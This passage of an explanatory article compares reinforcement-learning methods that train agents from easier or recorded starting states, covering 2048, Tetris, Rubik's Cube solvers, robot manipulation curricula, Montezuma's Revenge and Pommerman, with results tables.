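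There are few enough arrangements to solve the problem completely. For each one, the program finds the move with the best chance of success, averaging over the tiles that might appear next and following every line of play until it reaches the new 64 or a dead end. It saves the answers and looks them up during the game. With best play, the attempt succeeds nearly 80 percent of the time. An ordinary search couldn't work this out during play, because success or failure may be far more moves ahead than it can search.

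Tables grow very quickly as they cover more of the board. If two rows and a column can move, ten squares are free and the task is to build a 512. The same counting method gives up to 9¹⁰ arrangements, or about 3.5 billion. With two rows and two columns, it gives about 3 trillion. Many of these arrangements can't occur, but the growth explains how a program can need terabytes. The 2022 version of *2048 ai* takes 18 gigabytes of disk, while Choe's network takes about 15 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

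The tables also solve only part of the game. A search with a fairly simple scoring rule must first move the large tiles into the corner. According to the *2048 ai* documentation, this search occasionally gets stuck at the 2048 tile or below.

### Is the comparison like for like?

Comparing 14.75 percent with 8.4 percent is fair if both programs played complete games from the usual two starting tiles. The sampling error in Choe's result is only about 0.2 percentage points over 115,000 games, too small to explain the gap. But the programs use their resources very differently. One concentrates its computation in training and then chooses each move with a single pass through the network, while the other stores solved positions and searches during the game.

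A search program's strength also depends on how long it searches, so any quoted success rate should include the search time. With its 2022 tables, *2048 ai* made the 65,536 tile in 1.3 percent of games when it searched to depth 3, which took about three seconds per game. At depth 8, the rate was 3.5 percent and a game took about 24 minutes.

The rates for the 32,768 and 65,536 tiles are more informative than the headline comparison. The last column below gives the share of games reaching 32,768 that went on to reach 65,536.

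| Program | Games | 32,768 tile | 65,536 tile | Went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's first agent | 115,000 | 71.2% | 14.75% | 21% |
| *2048 ai*, depth 3 | 1,000 | 52.5% | 1.3% | 2% |
| *2048 ai*, depth 8 | 1,000 | 80.5% | 3.5% | 4% |

At depth 8, the search program was better than Choe's agent at making the 32,768 tile. But once it had that tile, it went on to make a 65,536 in only about one game in twenty-three, compared with one in five for Choe's agent. This second step is harder for any player because at most two squares can be empty just before a 65,536 appears, compared with three just before a 32,768.

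Choe's agent had its advantage in the part of the game where he had added extra practice, which would be expected if the late starts worked, but also if the tables in *2048 ai* suit the 32,768 tile better. With a 32,768 in the corner block, an agent must build a 128 instead of a 64 in the same seven free squares, which can fill all of them.

The documentation of *2048 ai* provides something close to a controlled test of the tables, reporting results at the same search depths with its smaller tables of 2019 and the larger ones of 2022. At depth 8, the larger tables clearly helped with the 32,768 tile, raising the rate from 72.1 to 80.5 percent, well outside the sampling error for 1,000 games each. The rate for the 65,536 tile rose from 2.8 to 3.5 percent, which is within the sampling error, so the test was too small to show whether the larger tables helped with that tile.

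### The correction

Choe also gave his first agent a hand-designed reward for arranging its tiles in a "snake", a pattern many human players use. The tiles descend in value along one row and back along the next, so each tile sits beside the one it will eventually merge with. For his 2026 follow-up, *Less is More: When Agents Learn Not Because But Despite My Doings*, he fixed a bug and removed the snake reward, and the rate at which the agent reached the 65,536 tile rose to 33.96 percent.

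Under the constant-risk model, the old rate corresponds to one fatal move in about 15,600 and the new one to one in about 27,600. The change, which partly involved removing something, therefore cut the agent's risk per move by over 40 percent.

The snake reward might have done harm for two reasons. An agent collects the bonus on every move that the pattern survives, so it can gain by protecting the pattern when breaking it would be safer or lead to a better merge. The snake may also not be the best pattern. According to the *2048 ai* documentation, it is inferior to the arrangement that program uses, which packs the large tiles into a corner block. The evidence is an exhaustive analysis of both arrangements with optimal moves. An agent rewarded for making snakes has less reason to discover the corner block.

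But we can't conclude from Choe's two rates that the snake reward caused the lower one, because the bug fix contributed to the same improvement. Separating their effects would take four sets of runs, one for each combination of bug or no bug and reward or no reward, with several random seeds per set.

PufferAI credits Choe as a PufferLib contributor but lists no post about 2048 on its site. The latest published rate for a PufferLib agent appears to be 33.96 percent. In 2026 posts collected in Backlist's *Reward eng should be the last resort in RL*, the library's founder, Joseph Suarez, recommends a curriculum with a simple reward over an elaborately engineered reward. Choe's second result fits that advice, although it is evidence only about the simple reward, not the curriculum. Suarez also ranks 2048 without domain knowledge as harder than many real-world problems.

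### Did the curriculum matter?

Choe's results show that a small network can often reach the 65,536 tile when its training includes hand-built boards. He appears not to have published a run that removed only these late starts, so we can't tell from his results how often the network would reach the tile without them.

Given the survival odds, the hand-built boards very likely helped early in training. The case that they helped near the end is much weaker, because by then the first agent was making the tile in one ordinary game out of seven and the improved agent in one out of three, so both got plenty of late-game practice without the boards. The curriculum may have saved time rather than made the result possible. It may also have led the agent to a better way of playing, or it may have held the agent back, as the snake reward did despite seeming sensible.

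Several features of PufferLib are also possible explanations. It trains with a variant of PPO, and PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes changes to the method that could matter in a long game. One change is to split the agent's experience into segments, usually of 64 observations, and train more often on those where the results differed most from the value function's predictions. In 2048 that could shift learning towards the moments before a loss, without changing where any game starts. PufferAI found that this doesn't help in every environment but can be a massive improvement when rewards are sparse.

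The library is also fast. PufferAI reports 500,000 to a million moves per second for networks of two to three million parameters in its harder games. If Choe's slightly larger network ran at a similar speed, it would have played about 2 to 4.5 billion moves in 75 minutes.

The 75 minutes is also the time for only one run. PufferAI describes the basic unit of computation in PufferLib as a sweep, in which a program trains many agents with different settings and looks for the best. Before version 3.0, PufferLib's developers ran about 200 experiments for each new game to get a good baseline. Someone starting on 2048 with no settings to copy would probably need much more than 75 minutes.

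A convincing test would train the same network from ordinary starts only, for the same number of moves and with equally careful tuning, and repeat both versions with several seeds. This would take little compute by the field's standards. Choe has instead proposed trying Go-Explore next, which returns the agent to states it has archived itself.

### Small budgets and ordinary starts

The agents in the July 2025 paper *2048* are neural networks that learned only from ordinary starts, but they may not be a fair substitute for the missing comparison. The best of them, Horizon-DQN (H-DQN), estimates the value of each move with a network that carries a memory of earlier moves. It predicts a range of possible scores instead of a single average, and bases each update on several moves. It had made a 2048 tile after 5,000 games, and after 9,000 its best tile was 4,096 and its average score was 6,536.

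That is one-sixteenth of 65,536, but the two agents differ far more in their amount of training than in their starting boards. A game with H-DQN's average score lasts a few hundred moves, so 9,000 games come to perhaps three million moves. Choe's agent probably had about a thousand times as many. Even an agent that already knew how to reach the 65,536 tile could play only a hundred complete games to it in three million moves.

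H-DQN was also still improving. The extra 4,000 games raised its average score by 15 percent and more than doubled its best score, though a best score depends heavily on one lucky game. In *ML2048*, tsangwpx used a plainer method, PPO, to train another small agent that did much better. It made the 2048 tile in over 85 percent of games and, very rarely, a 16,384 tile. H-DQN's 4,096 tile is therefore weak evidence about the limits of neural networks in this game, and it is no evidence about what late starts would have added.

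The paper's training also used a little hand-made guidance. The paper describes its agents as learning without reward shaping (adding rewards to guide behaviour), but it also lists a small bonus for rows and columns whose tiles are in order. This bonus is similar to Choe's snake reward, but milder. The paper suggests curriculum learning and planning ahead for future work.

### A useful bug in Tetris

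Choe also trained an agent for Tetris, where the player steers falling pieces of four squares into a stack. Complete rows disappear, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. He found something like a curriculum by accident, when a bug filled the agent's observation with noise. The agent played the late game better with the bug than without it.

The bug affected inputs that are either 0 or 1. For example, if seven inputs represent the seven piece shapes, the program should set the current piece's input to 1 and the other six to 0. If it doesn't reset the other six, the 1s from earlier pieces remain, and the observation shows several pieces at once. With pieces drawn at random, all seven inputs would be 1 after about eighteen pieces on average, and from then on they would give the agent no information. The mistake is easy to make in PufferLib because it doesn't clear these inputs automatically.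 PufferAI's documentation warns about it twice in a short list of common bugs.

Choe suggests that the noise helped because it made the agent play worse early in training, leaving it with untidy stacks full of gaps that it had to learn to rescue. An agent with clean observations soon learns to keep its stack low and tidy, so it rarely practises on the awkward stacks that eventually end its games. If so, the bug changed the states in which the agent practised, much as Choe's hand-built boards did in 2048.

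He then recreated the accident deliberately in two ways. One adds garbage lines, incomplete rows that push up the stack and give the agent a mess to clear. The other adds noise to the observation and reduces it as training proceeds, so the agent ends up with accurate information.

The garbage lines test his explanation better than the decaying noise does, because they change the stack but leave the observation accurate. If they bring the same benefit as the bug, practice on bad stacks is enough to produce it. The noise changes both what the agent sees and the stacks it ends up with, so success with it could have several explanations.

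One of these is that noise stops a network from relying too heavily on particular inputs. Researchers often add noise to training data for this purpose, and it can help even when the data come from the same situations. In Tetris, if the inputs for the pieces are unreliable, an agent might learn to use more of the information in the stack. Noise also varies the agent's moves, so it could have worked as ordinary exploration. Random moves did harm in 2048, but in Tetris the agent usually has time to recover from a badly placed piece.

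The settings could also be responsible. If Choe tuned the learning rate and other settings while the bug was present, they suited the agent with the bug and put the corrected agent at a disadvantage. Tuning each version separately would test this.

One could test the curriculum explanation more directly by saving the untidy stacks that the agent with the bug produced and training a second agent from them, with clean observations throughout. If the second agent played the late game just as well, the stacks would be the likely cause. If it did no better than an agent trained from empty boards, the benefit must have come from the noise.

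## Rubik's Cube and mazes: working outwards from the solved state

To build late 2048 boards by hand, Choe had to know roughly what a good late position looks like. For a puzzle with a known solved state, the designer only has to supply that state. The program finds other starting states by making moves away from it, and the agent learns the nearest ones first. This method, called a reverse curriculum, doesn't require a recording of anyone solving the puzzle.

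### Why random turns never solve the cube

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and only one is solved. Each of the six faces can make a quarter turn in either direction, so there are twelve possible moves. Every position can be solved in at most 26 quarter turns, but random turns almost never reach the solution. Over a very long run, they reach all positions equally often, so they reach the solved one about once in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns. At a million turns per second, that is about once every 1.4 million years.

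The cube is therefore a discovery problem, like the twenty-step chain. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with Go and chess, where every game ends with a result a program can learn from. Random turns of a cube can go on indefinitely without producing any reward.

Creating starting positions by scrambling a solved cube avoids having to search for the solved state. After k random quarter turns, the cube is at most k turns from the solution. If k is 1, one of the twelve possible moves solves it, so even an untrained agent choosing at random succeeds on its first move about one time in twelve. Larger values of k give harder cubes on average, but not always, because turns can cancel out. For example, the second turn of a scramble has a one in twelve chance of undoing the first.

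### Learning from scrambled cubes

McAleer and colleagues trained a network on such scrambles with a method called Autodidactic Iteration. The program scrambles many cubes and keeps every position along the way. For each position, it tries all twelve turns and uses the network to estimate the value of each resulting position. It then adds the reward for reaching that position to each estimate, which is 1 for the solved cube and −1 for any other. The network learns to predict the highest total as the original position's value and to choose the turn that produced it.

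The DeepCube solver combined the trained network with a tree search that concentrates on the moves the network scores highly. It solved all 640 test cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns, within an hour each. The median solution had 30 turns, and the median time was ten minutes. A conventional solver built on the mathematics of the cube took less than a second, but DeepCube's solution was at least as short as the conventional solver's in 55 percent of cases.

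Scrambling from the solved state did not by itself make training reliable. The network sometimes diverged or settled on a useless solution until McAleer and colleagues weighted each position by 1/k, where k is the number of scrambling moves, so that lightly scrambled cubes counted most. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration* (McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2019) explains that values close to the solved state are more trustworthy, and that the network needs them to learn the values further out.

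Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (2019), introduced a successor called DeepCubeA. Its network estimates J(s), the number of turns needed to solve position s. The training rule is

J(s) ← min over the twelve turns of [1 + J(next position)],

with J fixed at 0 for the solved cube.

Suppose a table stored J for every position and began with zeros. After one round of updates, every unsolved cube has the value 1, which is correct only for cubes one turn away. In the second round, those cubes stay at 1 because they have a solved neighbour, and all the others rise to 2. After r rounds, every cube within r turns of the solution has its exact distance, and every other cube has the value r. The table would be complete after 26 rounds. A network only approximates such a table, so DeepCubeA starts a new round when the network's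 error on the current round falls below a threshold.

Correct values spread outwards from the solved cube, so training has to include positions near it. DeepCubeA trained on 10 billion cubes. If these had been random positions, the chance of including even one that was a single turn from solved would have been about 3 in a billion. Instead, the program scrambled each solved cube with 1 to 30 turns, with every number equally likely, so about 330 million were one turn away.

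DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 of its test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3 percent of them. Its other solutions were two or four turns longer than the shortest. Like DeepCube, it used a search to choose its moves, so the perfect solve rate is not due to the network alone.

Later work shows that a larger search can find shortest solutions much more often. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler training rule, in which the network predicts how many random turns produced a given cube. To solve a cube, the program keeps only a fixed number of the most promising positions after each turn. When it kept about 262,000, it found shortest solutions for 75.4 percent of DeepCubeA's test cubes. When it kept 16.8 million, the same kind of network with the same amount of training reached 97.3 percent. Taking the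 best answer from 26 networks raised this to 98.4 percent. Beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference. The method also produced the first learned solver for the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes.

### Short random walks from good starts

Unlike a Rubik's Cube, which has twelve possible quarter-turns, a robot arm has joints that turn by continuous amounts, and a small random change to their angles can put the arm inside the table. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore generated new starting states by taking random actions in the simulator, which lead only to physically possible states.

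1. The list of starts initially contains only one state, in which the task is complete.
2. The program picks a random state from the list, resets the simulator to it and takes 50 random actions. It adds every state along the way to the list and repeats this until there are 10,000. It then draws 200 of them at random.
3. It adds 100 starts that were useful in earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle them.
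4. The agent plays episodes from these 300 starts and makes five policy updates. The reward is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
5. The program uses the same episodes to estimate the agent's success rate from each start. It keeps the starts with rates between 10 and 90 percent, and the next round's random walks begin from those.

The thresholds in the last step follow from how policy-gradient methods learn. Suppose the agent succeeds from a start with probability p and its value function predicts this correctly. A success then beats the prediction by 1 − p, and a failure falls short by p. The average size of the surprise is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is one half, 0.18 at either threshold and only 0.02 when p is 1 percent. If the agent always fails or always succeeds, there is no surprise, so the outcomes can't show it which actions were better. (Florensa and colleagues slightly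 discounted later rewards, so an agent could still learn to be faster from a start it had mastered.)

The estimated success rates can be rough. Each update used 50,000 steps, and a failed episode lasted 500 steps in most tasks, so five updates guarantee only about 500 episodes, or fewer than two per start. In the simplest maze, Florensa and colleagues also tried selecting starts by measuring success rates throughout the maze. The agent learned faster and reached better final performance, but the measurements required orders of magnitude more simulation.

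They tested the method on four tasks. In two mazes, a point or a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. In the other two tasks, an arm with seven joints had to slide a ring onto a tight-fitting peg, or insert a key in a lock and turn it. The baseline used the same learning algorithm but drew its starting positions uniformly from all those from which the agent would have to succeed, so from the beginning of training it had some easy starts mixed in with many impossible ones.

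The baseline succeeded in about 10 percent of attempts with the ring and 2 percent with the key, and only from positions very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to complete both tasks from a wide range of distant positions. The four-legged robot could learn its maze without the curriculum, but more slowly. In all four tasks, growing outwards from every recent start instead of only the good ones beat the baseline, but learning was slower than with the full method. Both the outward growth and the thresholds therefore seem to have helped.

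However, the test positions for the arm came from long random walks that started at the goal. The ring was already on the peg in 14 percent of the ring positions. More importantly, the test couldn't include positions that random walks from the goal never reach, so it couldn't reveal the method's weakness on them.

Even reachable positions may get too little practice. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an arm to grasp an object, and two runs of the same method mastered different regions around it. If the first good starts happen to lie on one side, the next walks begin there too, and the imbalance can grow. Chiu and colleagues reduced the problem by training several agents at once and periodically swapping the agents' value functions, which help to select the starts.

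The walks also spread in every direction, including away from where the agent must eventually start. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that grows a second set of intermediate goals from the ordinary start and steers the two sets towards each other. This could save a lot of work, because in open space with d dimensions, two regions that each cover half the distance have a combined volume of 2 × (1/2)ᵈ times that of one region covering all of it. That is a half in two dimensions but only 1/64 in seven, the number of joints in the arm.

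### A separate pace for each situation

Many tasks come in versions that differ in difficulty. A robot arm may have to move a block to another spot on the table or hold it at a point in the air. If one schedule moves the starting states further from the goal for both versions, the agent may lose the easy starts on the harder version before it has learned to grasp the block. A slower schedule wastes practice on the easier version.

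Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this conflict can make every shared schedule fail. Suppose the agent gets eleven episodes in each of two situations, each with an assisted or an ordinary start. It masters the first situation only with exactly one assisted start, and the second only with exactly ten. A schedule that gives both situations the same number of assisted starts must fail in at least one of them, while separate schedules can succeed in both. The proof assumes these requirements, so it doesn't show that such conflicts are common.

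Their method gives each situation its own set of starting points, usually with five levels of difficulty from nearly finished to the ordinary start. The level at which the agent currently practises is called the situation's frontier. After at least 15 attempts at a level, the program moves the frontier one level harder if the running average of successes is 80 percent or more, or one level easier if it is 15 percent or less. If the average stays between these thresholds for too long, the program tries a harder level. It also selects situations more often when the agent succeeds in them about half the time.

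Aphale and Singh tested the trained agents on six sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, from the ordinary start and in situations kept out of training. Compared with training only from ordinary starts, success rose from 0 to 100 percent both in a maze of connected rooms and in lifting a block into the air, from 46 to 95 percent in a task with a locked door, and from 2 to 73 percent in a second block-moving task. The gains were small in the two open mazes, from 62 to 63 percent and from 19 to 30 percent.

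These gains show that easier starts help, but they don't show that separate frontiers do. A single shared schedule gave almost the same learning curve as separate frontiers in several of the six sets, and a better one in the second block-moving task. Separate frontiers mattered more when Aphale and Singh trained one agent both to push an object and to place one on a shelf. The table shows that agent's average success over six runs.

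| Starts used in training | Pushing | Placing on a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start only | 88% | 0% |
| One shared schedule | 84% | 0% |
| One frontier per task | 84% | 76% |
| One frontier per situation | 74% | 62% |

Using a separate frontier for every situation overcame the failure on the shelf task but made pushing somewhat worse. Using one frontier for each of the two tasks did better on both, perhaps because pooling situations gives the program more attempts for judging each move of the frontier. Pooling works badly if the situations are too different. In another test, Aphale and Singh gave low and high targets the same label, and the shared frontier moved on once the agent had learned the low ones. The agent ended with 22 percent success on its worse group of targets, compared with 91 percent when each situation had its own frontier.

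The shared schedule also scored zero on the shelf task partly because the ladder was coarse. With nine levels instead of five and 50 percent more training, the shared schedule reached 89 percent and the separate frontiers 84 percent, though these are averages of only two runs. Smaller steps can apparently provide much of the benefit of separate frontiers.

The method requires more than a known goal. In the manipulation tasks, the levels of each ladder came from states along a successful solution. Aphale and Singh could also build ladders automatically for three of the six sets, but they needed a route planner or a scripted controller to solve each training situation.

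### When there is no way back

Florensa and colleagues assume that the designer knows at least one goal state and can reset the simulator to any state. They also assume that random actions have some chance of leading from the goal to every start the agent will face, and back. The cube meets this last condition, a form of reversibility, because every turn can be undone.

Suppose a maze begins on a ledge, and the agent has to jump down to reach the goal but can't climb back up. Random walks from the goal will explore the floor but never reach the ledge, so the curriculum can't teach the agent to jump. A one-way step that leads away from the goal does less harm. If a walk falls into a pit with no exit, the agent never succeeds from there, and the lower threshold removes the pit from the list of starts.

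Every move in 2048 is irreversible, like the jump from the ledge. The sum of the tiles rises with each move, so no board can occur twice in a game. If the goal is a 2,048 tile, random play from a board that has one leads only to later boards or to the end of the game. There is also no single goal state, because a 2,048 tile can appear on a vast number of different boards. Games in which the player can lose something permanently have a similar problem. If the agent starts with three lives and wins with one, play from the winning position can't lead back to the start.

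A program can sometimes generate earlier states even when moves can't be undone, if the designer knows the rules well enough to run them backwards. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Agostinelli and colleagues created DeepCubeA's training positions by starting from solved puzzles and pulling the boxes away. DeepCubeA then solved all 1,000 test puzzles.

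Backward moves are less useful in 2048. If a slide to the left leaves a row with only a 2,048 tile, that row could have held the same tile in any of four squares or two 1,024 tiles in any of six pairs of squares. A program could remove the newest tile and pick one of these ten possibilities for each such row, but the earlier board might rarely lead back to the later one because new tiles appear at random. With ten empty squares, a 4 appears in a particular one only 1% of the time. The program might also produce boards that never arise in competent play. Choe's hand-built boards carry the same risk, but boards saved during play don't.

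Designers of robot tasks can also construct starting positions directly. In *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that growing outwards from known states can be too local for difficult manipulation. Their program instead solves equations for positions in which objects touch without overlapping and the forces on them balance. Training starts from these positions, at first close to the goal and later further away. An arm trained this way to move a ball to any stable position succeeded in 93 percent of tests, averaged over five runs. The average was 53 percent without the gradual schedule and intermediate starting positions, and 29 percent with both but with starting positions made by dropping the objects at random.

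Using a recording of a successful attempt also avoids the need for reversible moves. The recorded states are already in order, and each one led to the goal, even if some of the moves can't be undone. *FlashRFCL* (2026) describes a two-stage method that first trains the agent by working backwards along each recording, then adds other initial states so that it also learns to succeed from starts the recordings don't cover.

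## Montezuma's Revenge and Pommerman: starting near the end of a recorded game

The best-known test of training from a recorded game is Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which random play almost never scores.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides a figure through a labyrinth, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding monsters. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, count three levels of 24 rooms each. The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the figure has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. It must then carry the key almost all the way back to its starting point and use it to open one of two doors. The figure loses a life if it falls badly or touches the skull, and then restarts in the same room.

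The chance of getting through all five parts is the product of the chances of getting through each one, as on the twenty-step chain. The game deducts no points for dying or standing still.

By 2015, the deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play many Atari games well. It estimates the value of each joystick action from the last four screens. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play. A version trained on many machines at once averaged 4 points, and a human player averaged 4,367.

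### Checkpoints in random order

Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 checkpoints from a person's play, each a copy of the console's memory, and started every training episode from a randomly chosen checkpoint. They called this human checkpoint replay. They hoped that some checkpoints would be close enough to a reward for a DQN agent to find it by random exploration, and that the agent would then learn to reach it from further away.

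After 50 million frames of training, the agent averaged 379 points, compared with 177 for random play. Both scores come from games that began at human checkpoints different from those used in training, so they don't show how well the agent would play from the ordinary start. Most of the training checkpoints had no reward nearby. The agent learned to collect nearby rewards, including the first key, but not to avoid monsters, since dying carried no penalty.

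Hosu and Rebedea also tried mixing recorded human moves into the training data without changing where games started. That agent averaged 218 points, though it trained for only 15 million frames.

### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen also started from a person's play, but they used the positions in reverse order. They recorded a single game with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The recorded game reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Their method later became known as the backward algorithm.

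1. The program places a marker at the end of the recording.
2. Each of 1,024 copies of the game picks a random starting point from a short stretch of the recording that ends at the marker. The network first receives the recorded moves just before that point, to fill its short-term memory, but it doesn't train on them.
3. The agent plays on from there, and PPO updates its policy using the game's own score. The episode counts as a success if the agent scores at least as many points as the recording did from the same point onward.
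4. If at least 20 percent of the episodes succeed, the program moves the marker back a little. Otherwise the marker stays where it is.
5. Training continues until the marker reaches the start of the game. The agent then no longer needs the recording.

In the first room, for example, the agent begins a single jump away from the key. Once it can make the jump, it begins halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope.

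The scheme on the twenty-step chain broke down when the agent was unreliable on steps it had already learned. A threshold of 20 percent can still require reliability on those steps, because the agent has to match the recording over the whole of the remaining game. The threshold therefore becomes harder to meet as the marker moves back. If one mistake ruins the attempt, the agent needs to get each move right 92.3 percent of the time when 20 moves remain, and 99.84 percent of the time when 1,000 remain.

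The rule also limits how much the agent can forget how to play the end of the game while it practises earlier parts. Successful episodes still run through the later parts, and if the agent loses too much skill there, the marker stops moving. But the agent practises the later parts less, because episodes that fail early never reach them.

The method was hard to tune because the agent had to play reliably. Salimans and Chen had to set PPO's entropy bonus carefully. If the agent's moves were too random, it made too many mistakes to match the recorded score over a long stretch, but if they were too predictable, it stopped trying alternatives and stopped learning.

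The trained agent scored 74,500 points from the ordinary start in about 12 minutes of play. It mostly followed the recorded route but picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known would reappear after a while, and then took a different route from the recorded one. An agent trained only to copy their moves would have had no reason to deviate from them.

Agents that imitated recordings without resetting the game had reached at most 41,098 points. Comparisons between published scores are rough because researchers added different amounts of randomness to their agents' moves. Without rewinding, expert players have scored more than ten times as much as the recording.

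Although the recording had largely solved the discovery problem, learning to play a 15-minute game reliably still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, or some 26 years of play at 60 frames a second. Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat the full experiment often enough to measure how consistent it was, and they report that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed to converge. They also found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall, two other Atari games. They suspected that the small, blurred images their network received were part of the reason, since they found these games hard to play from such images themselves.

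### Has the agent learned the game or one route?

Nearly all Atari games are deterministic, meaning the same actions from the same start always produce the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by repeating a memorised sequence of actions without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with a program called the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried and repeats the best one, with an occasional random change. In an earlier test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

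*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposes sticky actions as a standard way to expose such memorisation. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. In Space Invaders, this reduced the Brute's average score from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's hardly changed (673 to 687).

Many researchers had made the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start of each game. This changes the starting position, but everything after it remains deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is a stricter test, but a random action can make the character walk off a ledge through no fault of the agent. With sticky actions, an agent near a ledge can protect itself by choosing to stand still early enough.

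Salimans and Chen's agent still matched the recorded score in most games that started with up to 30 idle moves. It did badly on the harder test, sticky actions, where its average fell to 10,000 points, about as far as it fell with occasional random moves.

The agent had learned more than a list of actions. It acted at different intervals from the recording, so it could hardly ever reach exactly the recorded states and had to cope with similar ones. But it evidently couldn't cope with states far from the route. More recordings might help. *Go-Explore* (2019), which uses recordings produced by a program instead of a person, gave the backward algorithm ten of them for Montezuma's Revenge and kept a separate marker for each.

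### Does the order of the starts matter?

Salimans and Chen say that moving the start back gradually was vital, but they give no scores for an agent trained without it. Their result also can't be compared directly with that of human checkpoint replay, because their agent trained for a thousand times as many frames.

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar method in *Backplay* and did make the comparison. They start each game at a random point within a window of the recording, such as 8 to 15 moves before the end, and move the window back on a fixed schedule regardless of the agent's success rate.

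The agents first trained with PPO on 100 mazes of 24 by 24 squares. Each round of training lasted about 100,000 moves. For the first 350 rounds, the agent started up to three moves from the goal. The starting distance then increased to 4–7 moves, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63, for 350 rounds each, before training switched to the ordinary start.

The recordings came from a route-finding program. Some followed the shortest route, and others were five or ten moves longer. The table gives the share of mazes in which the agent reached the goal using at most five moves more than the shortest route.

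| Starts used in training | Shortest path recorded | 5 moves too long | 10 moves too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points on the recording | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Window moving back (Backplay) | 100% | 94% | 99% |

An agent that always began at the ordinary start learned nothing useful. Agents that began at states generated by random walks from the goal, as in Florensa and colleagues' method, scored between 51 and 77 percent.

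In the mazes, the order of the starts had little effect on the final result, but it did affect how quickly the agent learned. With recordings of the shortest path, Backplay succeeded in nearly every maze by about round 1,800, while random starts took until about round 3,000. The table may slightly understate Backplay's advantage because Resnick and colleagues report the best results for the other methods.

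The agents often found shorter routes than the recorded ones. With Backplay, they found the shortest route in 54 percent of the mazes when the recording was ten moves too long, and in 31 percent when the recording already followed the shortest route. All the recordings had the same length, so the mazes with wasteful recordings had shorter best routes and were probably easier. The difference therefore doesn't show that wasteful recordings are better.

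Resnick and colleagues also tried behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the recorded action in each state. The network copied the recordings perfectly, but further training with rewards didn't improve on them. One likely reason is that the network had seen only states from the recordings. None of the methods taught agents to solve new mazes.

### Four players and bombs

Pommerman is a harder test because it has opponents, chance and games of up to 800 moves. Four players begin in separate areas of an 11-by-11 grid and lay bombs to destroy wooden walls and each other. The last one standing wins. Resnick and colleagues trained their agent against three copies of the program that had won a Pommerman competition in June 2018. Their recordings came from games between copies of that program. The agent received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 otherwise.

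The order of the starts was crucial here. Agents trained with Backplay on recordings of the winning player learned to beat their opponents, while agents that started at random points on the recording or at the ordinary start learned almost nothing. Recording length probably explains much of the difference from the mazes, since a tenth of random starts fall within the last four moves of a 40-move recording, but only one in a hundred do when the recording is 400 moves long.

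The agent trained from the ordinary start also stopped using bombs. A bomb can kill the player who lays it, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to retreat does better in the short run by not using them. But without bombs it can't break out of its area or beat good opponents. The Backplay agent learned to use bombs and even "threw" them, a tactic that no previous competitor had shown, including the program that played the recorded games.

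Resnick and colleagues then gave the agent recordings of the player who came second. These recordings end in defeat, so many of the starting positions near the end must have been bad. Backplay still did much better than the other methods, although its results varied more between runs. The agent receives its rewards from the game and doesn't copy the recorded player, so it can learn from positions from which that player lost.

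An agent trained on recordings from 100 maps won at least 80 percent of its games on 50 of them. Resnick and colleagues write that it won more than half its games on every map, but their breakdown accounts for only 66 maps. On ten new maps, it won 416 of 1,000 games. Four equally strong players would each win about 20 percent, allowing for ties, so some of what the agent learned carried over to the new maps. Its win rate still varied widely by map, from 18 to 85 percent.

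### When should the start move back?

Resnick and colleagues found that moving the window too slowly only wasted time, while moving it too quickly harmed learning. The success rate often dropped sharply when the window moved and then recovered. Occasionally an agent's success rate fell to zero at the final switch to the ordinary start. Only some of these agents recovered, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

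They had first moved the window only once the agent reached a certain success rate. This worked but was too slow, and they concluded that the agent doesn't need to master one set of starts before going on to the next. Salimans and Chen also tried fixed schedules, but concluded that adjusting the start to the agent's progress was crucial.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Salimans and Chen required a success rate of only 20 percent, so they didn't wait for mastery either. Their recording was also much longer than a game of Pommerman. A fixed schedule has to allow enough time for every difficult passage, and a longer game gives the designer more chances to allow too little.

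### When a recording does not help

Resnick and colleagues calculated how much Backplay should reduce the number of moves an agent needs in a simplified problem, where the agent starts up to M moves from a goal and each move brings it closer with probability α. From the ordinary start, that number grows at least as fast as M × (1/α)^(M/2). It grows as M³/α if the agent starts at random points along the recording, and as M²/α if the starting point moves back one step at a time.

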